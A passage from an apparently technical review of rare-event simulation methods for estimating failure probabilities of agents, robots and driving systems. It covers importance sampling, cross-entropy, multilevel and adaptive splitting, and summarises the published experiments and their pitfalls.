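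The pendulum is a small system with only one push per time step. In early trials, both algorithms failed when the actions had many dimensions.

### Settling on one way of failing

With continuous pushes and one proposal, the policy-gradient estimates were on average 51% too low, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The proposal usually found only one of the two directions of falling, so it consistently counted about half of the failures, and repeating the whole procedure would give nearly the same wrong answer each time.

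Using two proposals solved this because each could specialise. Corso and colleagues assigned each run to the proposal most likely to have produced it, then refitted each proposal only to its own runs. One learned to push the pendulum left and the other learned to push it right. The value-based proposals did not specialise, probably because both learned from the same store of past runs.

Extra proposals help only if the search finds the other kinds of failure. A misleading score can prevent this, as Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) show in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*. One of their test systems has two random inputs, each following a standard bell curve. It fails if the first is above 4 or the second is above 5, and the first kind of failure is about 110 times as likely. But the score improves quickly as the second input rises to 2, while it hardly improves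 as the first input rises until that input passes 3.5. The best-scoring early runs therefore lead towards the less likely kind of failure.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO tried the improved cross-entropy method, which replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth one, so every run counts to some extent. With two inputs, its average estimate was 8% too low. They then spread each input over 50 random variables, leaving the failure probability unchanged. The average estimate fell to 2.7 in ten million, which was 116 times too low and almost exactly the probability of the less likely failure alone. The estimates varied by only 24% over 100 repetitions, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

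Kinnear and DiazDelaO's own method searches for each kind of failure separately before it fits a proposal. It tests the point halfway between two runs to decide whether they belong to the same kind. If the score there is lower than at both runs, it treats them as different kinds and keeps later searches out of the region already explored. In the 100-variable test, its average estimate was 4% too low, and it used fewer simulations than the improved cross-entropy method. It can still underestimate the risk if there are more kinds of failure than starting points the tester allows.

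### Too few settings, or too many

A family with too few settings may contain no good proposal. Suppose a system fails when a standard bell-curve input is above 4 or below −4, and the tester can only shift the curve. The failing inputs average zero, so the best fit is the original curve, and the method reduces to ordinary counting. If the tester can also change the curve's width, the fit increases the standard deviation from 1 to about 4.2, and about a third of the runs fail.

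Fitting more settings takes more runs. De Boer and colleagues suggest five to ten runs per setting for some optimisation problems, but even a large batch can be inadequate if a few runs carry almost all the weight, because those runs alone then determine the fit. This can happen in high dimensions. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (Uribe and Papaioannou, 2020) puts the practical limit for existing families at around a few hundred dimensions. Its method finds the few directions that matter most for failure and adapts the proposal only along those.

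Extra settings can also make the results worse in small problems. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) tested the improved cross-entropy method on a system with two inputs and four failure regions, two of which accounted for most of the failure probability. In the hardest version reported, the average estimate was off by 3.7% with a two-component proposal and by 58% with a four-component one.

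### Heavier tails and a missed third region

Gao and Karniadakis's "safe" method makes two changes to the improved version. It starts with 20 components and removes redundant ones, so the tester does not have to guess the right number. It also draws at first from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme inputs much more often than a bell curve does. As the search gets closer to real failures, the method gradually shifts to light-tailed components.

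One test had two inputs and three failure regions. The third region was easy to overlook because the score changed abruptly near it. Gao and Karniadakis made failure progressively rarer and ran each method 50 times, with 1,000 runs per round. For the rarest failures, the results were:

| Method | Error of the average estimate | Spread of the estimates | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
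| Safe version | 8.4% | 15% | 2.2 |
| Improved version, three components | 24% | 7% | 3.7 |
| Improved version, six components | 31% | 32% | 5.0 |

The improved version with three components had the most consistent estimates, but they were wrong by about a quarter because the search missed the third region. Doubling the number of components did not help, because there were no runs from that region to fit them to. The heavy tail made early runs more likely to land there but did not fully solve the problem, since the safe version's error still grew from 0.3% to 8.4% as failures became rarer.

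The protection also applies mainly during the search, because the heavy-tailed share falls almost to zero by the final round. A region that the search missed is therefore unlikely to appear in the final estimate. A defensive mixture instead keeps a fixed share of ordinary runs to the end.

The heavy tail also doesn't help much in high dimensions. Nearly all of a high-dimensional bell curve lies in a thin shell at about the same distance from the centre, and so do most failures, so drawing more distant points mostly wastes runs. Gao and Karniadakis varied the dimension only from 2 to 20, and they acknowledge that in high dimensions their proposal effectively reverts to the original light-tailed one.

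## Splitting: building rare failures out of common stages

Unlike importance sampling, splitting doesn't change the probabilities in the simulation. The tester runs the agent under its ordinary rules, saves the state of each run that gets closer to catastrophe than most, and starts several new runs from that state.

Kahn and Harris described splitting for simulated particles in 1951. Under their rule, a particle that passes into a more important region becomes two, each with half the original weight (quoted in Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*).

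The tester picks a series of rising levels of a score, ending in catastrophe. A run has to pass each level on the way, so the failure probability is a product:

p = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(catastrophe, given the last level)

Each factor can be large enough to estimate by counting, even when p is tiny. The cross-entropy method also raises a threshold in rounds, but only to fit a proposal distribution.

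In the example walk, the levels are states 2 to 6. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 episodes from each of states 1 to 5 and stops each episode when it reaches the next state up or ends safely at 0.

| Stage | True chance | Successes in 1,000 runs (one possible result) | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.100 | 94 | 1.0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.110 | 112 | 2.1 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.111 | 118 | 3.2 |
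| 4 to 5 | 0.111 | 107 | 4.3 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.111 | 121 | 5.4 |

These results multiply to 1 in 62,173, 7% above the true failure probability. The relative standard error is about 20%, and the 5,000 runs take 16,000 steps. Counting would need about two million steps for the same accuracy. Importance sampling with the best proposals needs far fewer steps than splitting, but the tester has to find such a proposal and know the probabilities that it changes.

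Splitting doesn't require those probabilities, so it can be used when a simulator is too complicated for anyone to write them down. The simulator must be able to restart from a saved state that includes everything affecting the future, such as the agent's memory as well as the car's position.

### Three ways to organise the copies

The walk is unusually simple because every run enters a level in the same state. A car can come within two metres of a pedestrian at many speeds and angles, so the tester has to save the actual states in which runs arrive. The fixed-effort version works like this:

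1. Start N runs, and stop each one at the first level or at a safe end.
2. Record the share that reached the level, and save their states.
3. Draw N starting points at random from the saved states, with repeats, and run each to the next level or a safe end.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to catastrophe, then multiply the shares.

The amount of work per stage is predictable, but the tester has to finish one stage before starting the next.

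In the version that Glasserman and colleagues analyse, each run instead splits into a fixed number of copies, R, whenever it reaches a new level. With nine copies at each of states 2 to 5 of the walk, each catastrophe has a weight of 1/9⁴, or 1/6,561. The estimated probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of initial runs.

The best R is about one divided by the chance of passing a stage, so that on average one copy gets through. With too many copies, their number grows rapidly from stage to stage, and with too few, they die out. If the walk's catastrophe were at state 21 and the tester used 20 copies per stage, including 20 at the start, each batch would produce nearly eight million catastrophes on average. With five copies per stage, fewer than one batch in 100,000 would produce any. Smaller mistakes also mattered when Glasserman and colleagues estimated a probability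 of 5.4 × 10⁻³⁰ in a queueing test. Their relative error was 12% with nearly the best number of copies and 258% with about 38% more. With about 24% fewer, the estimate was a quarter of the true value.

RESTART reduces the computation spent on copies that fall back to lower levels. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (1996) traces the method to 1991 work on computer and communication systems. A run splits every time it crosses a level upwards, even a level it has crossed before. When copies fall below the level where they split, RESTART drops all but one. The remaining copy regains the full weight and can split again if it crosses back up.

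Glasserman and colleagues save computation more crudely, by stopping any run that falls ten places below its starting level. This introduces a small bias, because such a run could still have recovered. In the queueing test, stopping these runs let them complete 3.4 times as many repetitions in the same computing time, and the relative error fell from 22% to 12%.

Both versions need levels chosen in advance. Adaptive multilevel splitting finds them as it goes:

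1. Run N complete episodes and give each a score equal to the highest level it reached.
2. Find the lowest score, and discard the K runs that have it. Usually K is 1, but there may be ties.
3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, up to the moment when the survivor first exceeded the lowest score. From there, continue the copy with fresh randomness.
4. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by 1 − K/N.
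5. Repeat from step 2 until every run has reached the top level. If the top level does not guarantee a catastrophe, multiply by the share of runs that actually failed.

If all N runs tie below the top level, there is no survivor to copy, and the estimate is zero.

Ties are common when the score takes only a few values. In the walk, about 900 of the first 1,000 runs never get above state 1, so the first round discards all of them. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, tested discarding only one run per round even when several tie. When the true probability was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the average estimate was about 86 times too low.

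### How the variance shrinks

If the tester divides p into n equally likely stages and runs N independent episodes in each, the relative variance is approximately

n(p^(−1/n) − 1)/N

For the walk's failure probability, the factor multiplying 1/N is 66,429 with one stage, which is ordinary counting. It falls to 513 with two stages, 41 with five and 15 with twenty, and approaches −ln p, or 11.1, as the number of stages n grows. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, gives this limit and notes that equally likely stages have the lowest variance for a given n.

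More stages also require more runs, so with independent stages, adding more eventually stops being worthwhile. Glasserman and colleagues cite a recommendation that about 14% of the runs should pass each stage. The adaptive version can use much finer stages because it reruns only the episodes it discards.

In the ideal case, the adaptive version reaches the limit. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, prove that its relative variance is about −ln(p)/N for large N, whatever fixed number of runs the tester discards per round. The relative variance of counting is about 1/(pN). To estimate a failure probability of one in a billion with a relative standard error of 10%, the ideal adaptive version needs about 2,070 runs at a time and has to replace runs about 43,000 times. This is a tiny fraction of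 the work of counting, which needs 10¹¹ episodes.

The ideal case assumes that the score varies continuously, so that ties never happen, and that the tester can draw a new, independent run from all those that exceed any given score. The first assumption fails for the walk because its score can only be a whole number. This is why 1,000 runs per stage give an error of 20% instead of the ideal 10.5%. The second fails in most real simulators because a copy shares its past with the run it came from.

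Discarding a fixed share of the runs each round reduces accuracy only slightly. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, suggest keeping three-quarters. With a probability like the walk's and a continuous score, this takes 38 intermediate levels and gives an ideal relative variance of about 12.9/N, not far above 11.1/N. They also prove that, for large samples, choosing levels from the runs gives estimates as accurate as using fixed levels in the best positions.

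Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, drop the assumption of independent new runs and analyse the algorithm with copying. Their result covers processes that move continuously and are random enough to cross each level cleanly. For a large number of runs, the relative variance is

(1/N) × [−ln p + (2/p²) × ∫ V(u) u du], with u running from p to 1

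Here u is the share of ordinary runs that reach a level, and V(u) is the variance of the failure probability h among the states in which they first reach it. If the states at each level are equally dangerous, V(u) is zero and only the ideal variance remains. If a level mixes harmless states with a few very dangerous ones, the factor 1/p² makes the extra term very large.

The formula applies only when N is large, and it gives no minimum N. Cérou and colleagues also prove that the average squared error is at most 6/N for every N, but bringing that bound down to the square of the walk's failure probability would take about 26 billion runs at a time.

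### Unbiased, but not always reliable

Copying runs with the correct weights doesn't bias the estimate, because the average total weight of the runs in any state is the same as it would be without copying. This argument covers RESTART and the version with a fixed number of copies. The adaptive version is harder to prove unbiased, because its levels depend on the same runs as its estimate. Earlier proofs covered only the ideal case, but Bréhier and colleagues prove that, for processes that move in discrete steps, the adaptive estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of runs, provided the tester handles ties correctly.

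Botev and L'Ecuyer (2019), in *Sampling via Splitting*, point out that such proofs mostly concern quantities that are zero unless the rare event happens, such as the failure probability. The proofs don't cover the average speed at which failing cars crash, for example, because that is a ratio of two estimates.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong almost every time. If the tester uses only ten runs per stage in the walk, 85% of repetitions die out and return zero. The other 15% average 6.7 times the true value, so the overall average is exactly right. Bréhier and colleagues recommend many repetitions with few runs each, since separate computers can do them at the same time. This works if the tester averages all the repetitions, including the zeros. For the walk, dividing 16,000 steps among about 250 repetitions of this size would give a relative standard error of 27%, compared with 20%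 for one repetition with 1,000 runs per stage.

Copies also make a sample look more informative than it is. If the tester starts 10,000 runs of the walk and uses nine copies at each level, about 990 catastrophes occur. If these catastrophes were independent, the relative standard error would be about 3%, but it is 6.7% because many of them descend from the same early run. In one test by Bréhier and colleagues, all 20 final runs descended from two of the original 20. A tester should therefore calculate the standard error from whole repetitions, or from the families descended from each initial run, not from individual catastrophes.

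### The score decides which runs survive

The best score is the failure-probability function h, because every state at a given level is then equally dangerous. The adaptive version depends only on how the score orders the states. In the walk, the state's number orders them the same way as h, so it works just as well.

A tester rarely knows h, and a plausible substitute can mislead. Suppose the score for a car is its distance from the nearest vehicle. Cars crawling in a traffic jam get very close but seldom crash badly, while a car approaching a junction too fast may be unable to avoid a crash when it is still 50 metres away. Splitting would discard the fast car early and fill the sample with copies of the traffic jam.

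Glasserman and colleagues found a case of this with two queues in series. They wanted the probability that the second queue grows to a length b before the system empties, and used the length of the second queue as the score. This worked when the second queue was the bottleneck. When the first was the bottleneck, the results were:

| Length b | True probability | Estimate | Reported relative error |
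|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.82 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9% |
| 60 | 3.47 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9.61 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 73% |
| 100 | 3.16 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7.85 × 10⁻³² | 188% |

The last estimate is 40 times too low. A long second queue usually forms when the first queue builds up and then drains into the second. But most runs in which the second queue is half full have an almost empty first queue, so splitting mostly copies runs that are unlikely to fill it. *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1998) shows that the levels have to follow the most likely path to failure, and that even then splitting often falls short of asymptotic efficiency. Choosing good levels can thus take the same understanding of how the system fails as choosing a good proposal.

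The error can also be invisible in the data, as Bréhier and colleagues show with a particle that can travel between two valleys by an upper or a lower channel. The probability of crossing was about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and roughly three-quarters of it came from the upper channel. They used 100 runs per repetition and repeated the whole procedure six million times. When the score was the particle's horizontal position, the successful runs fell into these groups:

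| Channel used by the successful runs | Share of nonzero repetitions | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower only | 99% | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Both | 1% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Upper only | 0.04% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

Nearly every repetition missed the more important channel and gave about a quarter of the true value. The few that found it gave about 2,000 times the true value. In another analysis of the same test, the 100 largest estimates out of six million accounted for 77% of the average. A tester who ran 100 repetitions would have a 96% chance of seeing no upper-only repetition. The estimates would then agree reasonably well with one another, and the calculated standard error would be far too small.

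The estimate is unbiased, but any practical number of repetitions will probably give too low a value, which understates the danger. Researchers call this apparent bias.

Bréhier and colleagues got much better results when the score was the distance from the starting valley. About half of the successful repetitions then used each channel, and removing the 100 largest estimates lowered the average by only 10%. But 38% of repetitions with this score returned zero, compared with 8% for the worse score, so a tester who chose the score with the fewest zeros would have chosen the worse one.

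Having several routes to failure seems to matter more here than how rare the failure is. Bréhier and colleagues ran a second test with either one route or two. With one route, four different scores performed about equally well, even for a probability too small to measure by counting failures in 600 million runs. With two routes, the score that treated the routes unequally gave much more erratic estimates than the others.

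They recommend repeating the estimate with several scores until the confidence intervals overlap. All correct scores give the same estimate on average, so a disagreement shows that at least one set of repetitions is too small. In a harder version of the two-channel test, six million repetitions were not enough to make the intervals overlap. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the scores might miss the same route. The tester can also estimate h from the runs and use that estimate as the next score. Errors in h increase the variance of the probability estimate but don't bias it.

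### Failures with no warning

Splitting cannot speed up the estimation of a failure that has no earlier stages. Suppose the walk has the hidden fault from the importance sampling example, which causes a catastrophe in one episode in 10,000, and the fault strikes at the start. The total failure probability is then about 0.000115. With 1,000 runs in the first stage, 90% of repetitions miss the fault and give about 0.000015, nearly eight times too low. If the fault appears once, the estimate is about 0.001, nearly nine times too high. Finding the fault takes as many first-stage runs as ordinary counting would take episodes.

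A finer score helps if the fault develops gradually but the tester isn't measuring its progress. For example, brakes may overheat for several minutes before they fail, while the distance to the nearest car stays the same. Adding brake temperature to the score would provide the intermediate stages that splitting needs.

### Simulators without fresh randomness

Copying a run is useful only if the copies can turn out differently. In the framework of Corso and colleagues, all variation comes from disturbances such as sensor noise. Restarting a run with the same disturbances produces the same run, so each copy needs new disturbances. The variance result of Cérou and colleagues also needs extra conditions if the motion is deterministic.

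When chance affects only the starting conditions, such as the shape of a track, the tester has no new disturbances to draw. The tester can instead copy the starting conditions of a high-scoring run, change them slightly at random, and simulate the whole episode again. The tester keeps the change if the new score is above the current level, and otherwise goes back to the copied conditions. Cérou and Guyader study this version, in which the random changes must preserve the original distribution of starting conditions. This version needs no saved states from the middle of an episode, but the copies remain very similar after only a few small changes.

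### Scores that take time into account

A state's danger can depend on how much time is left. In *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018) consider failures in which a quantity is above a limit at a fixed time, such as a reactor being too hot when a shift ends. If the score is just the temperature, every run may exceed the limit and then cool down before the shift ends. The algorithm then stops because all the runs have reached the top level, but none has failed, so it estimates the failure probability as zero. Bréhier and Lelièvre solve this with scores that depend on both time and temperature, designed so that a run reaches the top level only if it fails.

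*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) studies systems in which each part has a timer for its next failure or repair. In its example, the whole system fails only if a backup power supply fails before the mains does. In the shortest route to failure, the backup fails twice, each time almost as early as it can, while the mains lasts as long as possible. Earlier scores used the timer values that the simulation had already drawn, so a run scored highly only if it happened to draw the right combination.

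Dengler and colleagues let the simulation redraw the timers' remaining times, since only the time already elapsed is settled. The new times come from their distribution given the elapsed time. The score measures how close the system could come to failure under any of these remaining times, so more runs score highly and get copied. The gain depends on the timers having limits, because if every timer can take any positive value, redrawing makes the score the same as one that ignores timers.

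They also include the total elapsed time in the score. When the question is whether the system fails within a set period, the simulation can stop any run that no longer has enough time to fail, without biasing the estimate. In their tests on models of repairable systems and a queueing network, these changes made the estimates substantially more accurate.

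## Experiments on simulated robots, vehicles and networks

For a simulated robot or car, unlike the example walk, nobody can work out the exact failure probability. Researchers usually run the simulator long enough to count failures directly and use the resulting estimate as a reference, although it is often based on only a few failures. The experiments differ in how much of the simulator the tester could control, which determines where else the methods would work.

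### Raising the rate of rare events

If a rare event does not depend on the agent's actions, the tester can make it more common in the simulator and correct the TD updates for the change. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, did this for events such as a gust of wind that knocks over a robot. In their model, a rare event happens at each step with a small probability ε, and otherwise the environment behaves normally. The tester can change only ε and does not need to know the ordinary transition probabilities, whereas the scheme of Ahamed and colleagues requires knowing and controlling every transition probability.

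The simulator produces rare events with a higher probability, ε̂. Each step then gets a weight w, which is ε/ε̂ if a rare event happened and (1−ε)/(1−ε̂) if not. In its simplest form, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + η[w(r + γV(s')) − V(s)]

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and η the step size.

The algorithm also adjusts ε̂ for each state as it learns. It keeps running averages of how much rare events and ordinary steps contribute to the state's value, and sets ε̂ to the rare events' share of the total. If rare events account for a quarter of a state's value, they happen on about a quarter of the simulated steps from that state. Frank and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the true values.

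However, the tester has to supply the true ε, because the algorithm takes the frequency of rare events as given and estimates only how much they affect the agent's total reward. Every rare event's weight is proportional to ε, so entering twice the true rate roughly doubles the estimated effect of rare events. Frank and colleagues say ε may be learnable from data, but expect this to be difficult in practice.

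They first tested the algorithm on random chains with ten ordinary states and one rare state, which the agent entered with probability 0.001 per step. Entering the rare state gave an average reward of 10,000, and an ordinary step gave about 1. With these rewards, the formula for ε̂ gives about 0.27, or 270 times the true rate. They counted every 2,300 steps of ordinary TD as one, so that each counted step had a 90% chance of including a rare event. Averaged over 70 runs, the new algorithm was still more accurate than ordinary TD, and it did almost exactly as well as the scheme of Ahamed and colleagues.

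The larger test used a simulated telecommunications network for ten North American cities. The policy connected the cities with nine links and added capacity when a link was 90% full. With so few links, a break in any one split the network in two and led to large penalties for undelivered traffic. The algorithm raised the daily chance of a broken link from 0.00896 to 0.155. Its estimates settled quickly, while those of ordinary TD varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value. This saved considerable time because each episode covered ten years and the simulator had to route the traffic for every day.

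The network also shows how easily the input rate can be wrong. Frank and colleagues say that each link fails about once in 1,460 days, which gives a daily chance of 0.0061 for nine links. Their figure of 0.00896 would be right if each link failed once in 1,000 days. Entering 0.00896 when the true rate was 0.0061 would overstate the cost of broken links by 46%.

The method is much less useful when a catastrophe develops through a series of ordinary steps. In the walk, the only transition into catastrophe is the step from state 5 to state 6, which already has a 10% chance. Changing that chance could at best reduce the number of episodes needed for a 10% error from 6.6 million to about 740,000, because only one episode in 7,381 reaches state 5.

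*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) later extended the approach from evaluating a fixed policy to learning a better one. Its agent decides which server should run a mobile user's computing tasks and whether to pay for a backup elsewhere. The agent trains in a simulator where servers fail more often than usual, then runs where they fail at the natural rate. Siew and colleagues report that this cut the costs of server failures considerably compared with ordinary Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions are best. They assume that the agent's choices do not affect whether a server fails.

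### Learning which disturbances cause failures

Many failures depend on what the agent does. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the rest of the environment as an opponent that learns to make the agent fail. The opponent might control another car or the errors in a spacecraft's thrusters. The tester must be able to set these disturbances and know their original probabilities, but need not know how the simulator calculates the next state.

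The method adapts Ahamed and colleagues' scheme, including its weighted TD updates, to these disturbances. After each step, it makes the disturbance more likely if the estimated failure probability rose and less likely if the estimate fell.

Xu and colleagues first tested their method on a small grid in which the agent had to avoid moving lava and failed about four times in 1,000. Their method settled on the right value after an average of 552 episodes, while counting took 19,306. Its episodes were longer, so it cut simulation steps by a smaller proportion, about nine-tenths. They stopped each method when its estimate had changed by less than 1% over 2,000 steps, which can also happen when the estimate is wrong.

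For continuous problems, they estimated the failure probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can learn from few data points. They were concerned that a neural network would learn little from the few failures among so many safe steps. The tests were two versions of a left turn across another car's path and a lunar landing. The table gives the average estimate over five runs as a multiple of the true value, with the standard deviation relative to the true value in brackets:

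| Method | Easier turn (true value 0.063) | Harder turn (0.0000017) | Lunar landing (0.0013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned opponent | 0.99 (99%) | 1.6 (169%) | 0.98 (98%) |
| Learned opponent, states divided into cells | 0.88 (7%) | 1,441 (8,800%) | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, states divided into cells | 0 | 0 | 0.10 (5%) |
| Counting | 1.04 (104%) | 0 | 1.06 (32%) |

On the harder turn, using the learned opponent gave an estimate of the right order of magnitude after about 1,000 episodes. Simply counting crashes would require 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one. But the estimates varied so much between runs that a single run could be wrong by a large factor. Xu and colleagues also had to make the other car's behaviour more varied than usual at first, so that there would be some crashes to learn from.

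The landing results support the method less clearly. The paper's text says that the method's estimates varied less than those from counting, but the published figures show that they varied about three times as much.

The cross-entropy method caused crashes more often than the learned opponent in both driving tests, yet its estimates of the crash probability were close to zero. A tester who chose between the two by counting crashes would therefore have picked the wrong one. Xu and colleagues suspect that the cross-entropy method concentrated on a few of the ways to crash.

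### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues studied agents that rarely failed after training. One was a simulated humanoid trained to stand without falling. Of five trained humanoids, the typical one fell once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. A second agent drove a racing car. The tester could choose only the humanoid's starting posture or the shape of the car's track.

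The agents had failed more often earlier in training, so Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on the existing records of those failures. The predictor estimated the chance of failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. Uesato and colleagues then used its predictions for the final agent to choose starting conditions for importance sampling.

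The ideal proposal here differs from the one for a tester who controls every step. If f(x) is the chance of failure from starting conditions x, it is

q(x) ∝ p(x) √f(x).

The square root is there because the tester cannot control what happens after the start. The average squared weight of the failures is the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x), which this choice of q minimizes. If one posture is 100 times as dangerous as another, the tester should increase its frequency relative to the other only tenfold. To sample from q, the tester draws postures from the original distribution and accepts each with probability √f(x). This takes little time because the predictor is much faster than the simulator.

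The results were:

| Task | Humanoid: counting | Humanoid: predictor | Driving: counting | Driving: predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure (median agent) | 110,000 | 33 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure probability within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 510,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 | 750 |

To find one failure, the tester can keep trying the starting conditions that look worst. The gain is much smaller when the tester is estimating the failure probability, because that also requires sampling the other likely ways of failing.

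Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. When they evaluated the versions by counting failures, 36 never failed, so a tester could only have picked one of these at random. Choosing with the predictor instead gave a version that was more than three times as safe. Separate tests with 160,000 episodes per version showed that safety did not improve steadily during training, so taking the latest version would not have been a good strategy.

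#### Do weaker agents fail in similar ways?

The method assumes that the starting conditions that are most dangerous for weaker agents are also the most dangerous for the agent being tested. If the chance of failure is g(x) × k, where g depends only on the starting conditions x and k only on the agent, then the records from weaker agents show which starting conditions are dangerous. An error in k does not matter because the tester needs only the relative danger of different starting conditions.

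In the walk example, suppose an earlier, weaker version of the agent stepped up with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. It would fail in one episode in 120, about 550 times as often, so its failure-probability function would be much easier to estimate. A tester who can control each step could put that function into the formula for the ideal step-by-step proposal. The current agent would then need about 1,500 episodes for a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 6.6 million for counting failures. The weaker agent's failure probabilities are far too high for the current agent, but they rank the states correctly and partly capture how quickly the danger grows.

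Uesato and colleagues found some evidence that the assumption held for their agents. They restarted the five final humanoids from the postures that had led to falls during training. One of the five never fell from these postures, though it still fell from others. The predictor found failures in all five, taking 56 episodes on average for the hardest one, so it had generalized beyond the specific postures that led to falls in training.

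They also compared their probability estimates with direct counts from 20 million episodes of the humanoid and five million of the driving agent. They argue that the estimates would have varied widely if the predictor had missed any important failures. But an importance sampling estimate can be stable and still miss an entire way of failing, which weakens this argument. The main test also allowed errors of up to a factor of three, so an estimate that missed half the failures could have passed. They found similar advantages over counting when they allowed smaller or larger errors.

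All the weaker agents were earlier or noisier versions of the final one. If an agent learns to take corners faster near the end of training, it may start to crash in ways that do not appear in the older records. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. They suggest also running ordinary episodes, and estimating the failure rate from those episodes if several end in failure. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it will not reveal a new kind of failure that is too rare to occur in those episodes.

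#### The case against cross-entropy and subset simulation

Uesato and colleagues did not test the cross-entropy method or subset simulation, a relative of splitting that modifies the inputs of high-scoring runs. They say neither would work well with a yes-or-no failure signal, and that fitting a cross-entropy proposal to the final humanoid would take far more than 300,000 episodes.

That is right for the signal they used, but better signals were available. The simulator recorded a fall when the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 metres, so the score could have been the lowest head height in each episode. For the driving agent, it could have been the closest distance to a wall. Only a test could have shown whether these scores would lead the search towards the wrong failures, as poor scores do in other problems.

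### Splitting on driving software

Later researchers used graded scores to test driving systems. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied splitting to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. They ran it in a driving simulator, on a highway with five other cars, for up to ten seconds at a time. The weather, starting positions and behaviour of the other cars varied.

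The score was the shortest time to collision during a run. Scores below 0.1 seconds counted as failures, which included extremely dangerous near misses as well as crashes. The method needed only this score from each run, so it could treat OpenPilot as a black box. It used the version of splitting that reruns whole simulations from slightly changed conditions.

The failure rate was about 1 in 10,000 simulations, or one in 1,250 miles. For failures this rare, splitting had up to ten times less variance than counting with the same number of simulations, but counting was better for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then fitted an importance sampling proposal to the failures that splitting had found. This reduced the variance about a hundredfold compared with counting, even after allowing extra runs for counting to match the computation used in the search. Their reference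 value came from about 160,000 ordinary simulations, which would contain only about 16 failures, so it is uncertain by about 25%.

The failures fell into four groups, according to whether it was sunny or rainy and whether the difference in speed between the cars was small or large. In one crash, direct sunlight blinded the camera. The vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software did not account for this and accelerated into that car. Separate tests of the vision and planning software would have missed this problem.

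The rate of one in 1,250 miles applies to the simulator and may not match the rate on real roads. For example, the simulated car had no radar, while most cars with OpenPilot did. Radar might have prevented some of the crashes. Norden and colleagues point out that their estimates are unbiased only if the model of ordinary traffic is right.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, studied a car that had to change lanes around an obstacle. The only randomness came from a model of the car's sensor errors, fitted to real data. The score measured how close the car came to breaking a traffic rule. The simulator could resume from the middle of a run, so they could use adaptive multilevel splitting in its usual form. They started with 250 runs and replaced 25 per round.

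| Traffic rule | Rate in 100,000 ordinary runs | Splitting | Cross-entropy importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.0088 ± 0.0062 | 0.000007 |
| Keep traffic flowing | 0.0036 | 0.0047 ± 0.0034 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.0020 | 0.0015 ± 0.0021 | 8 × 10⁻²² |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 0.000048 | 0.00035 ± 0.0018 | 0 |

Splitting's average estimates were close to the reference values for the three more common violations. For the rarest, the average was seven times the reference value. That reference value comes from only about five violations, but the resulting uncertainty is too small to explain the gap. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that replacing too few or too many runs per round often left all the runs with the same score, so the algorithm had no better run to copy.

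Innes and Ramamoorthy compared splitting with counting over 250 runs, and counting found no violations of the three rarer kinds. This comparison understates what counting can do, because splitting also simulates new runs in every round. To reach a probability of 0.002, splitting needs about 59 rounds and nearly 1,500 partial runs. Even if a partial run takes only half as long as a full one, counting could use the same time for about 990 full runs, with a relative standard error of 71%. If the ± figures in the table are standard deviations, splitting's was 105%. On the same assumptions, counting is also more precise for the other two common violations, which agrees with Norden and colleagues' finding that splitting is worthwhile only for rarer events. Innes and Ramamoorthy say that their method's varying number of simulations complicates comparisons of efficiency.

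Cross-entropy importance sampling went wrong in much the same way as in the tests by Xu and colleagues. As its proposal distribution got better at producing disruptions to the traffic flow, its estimate of their probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy think the proposal had learned to produce a small set of unlikely failures.

### A walking robot in 2026

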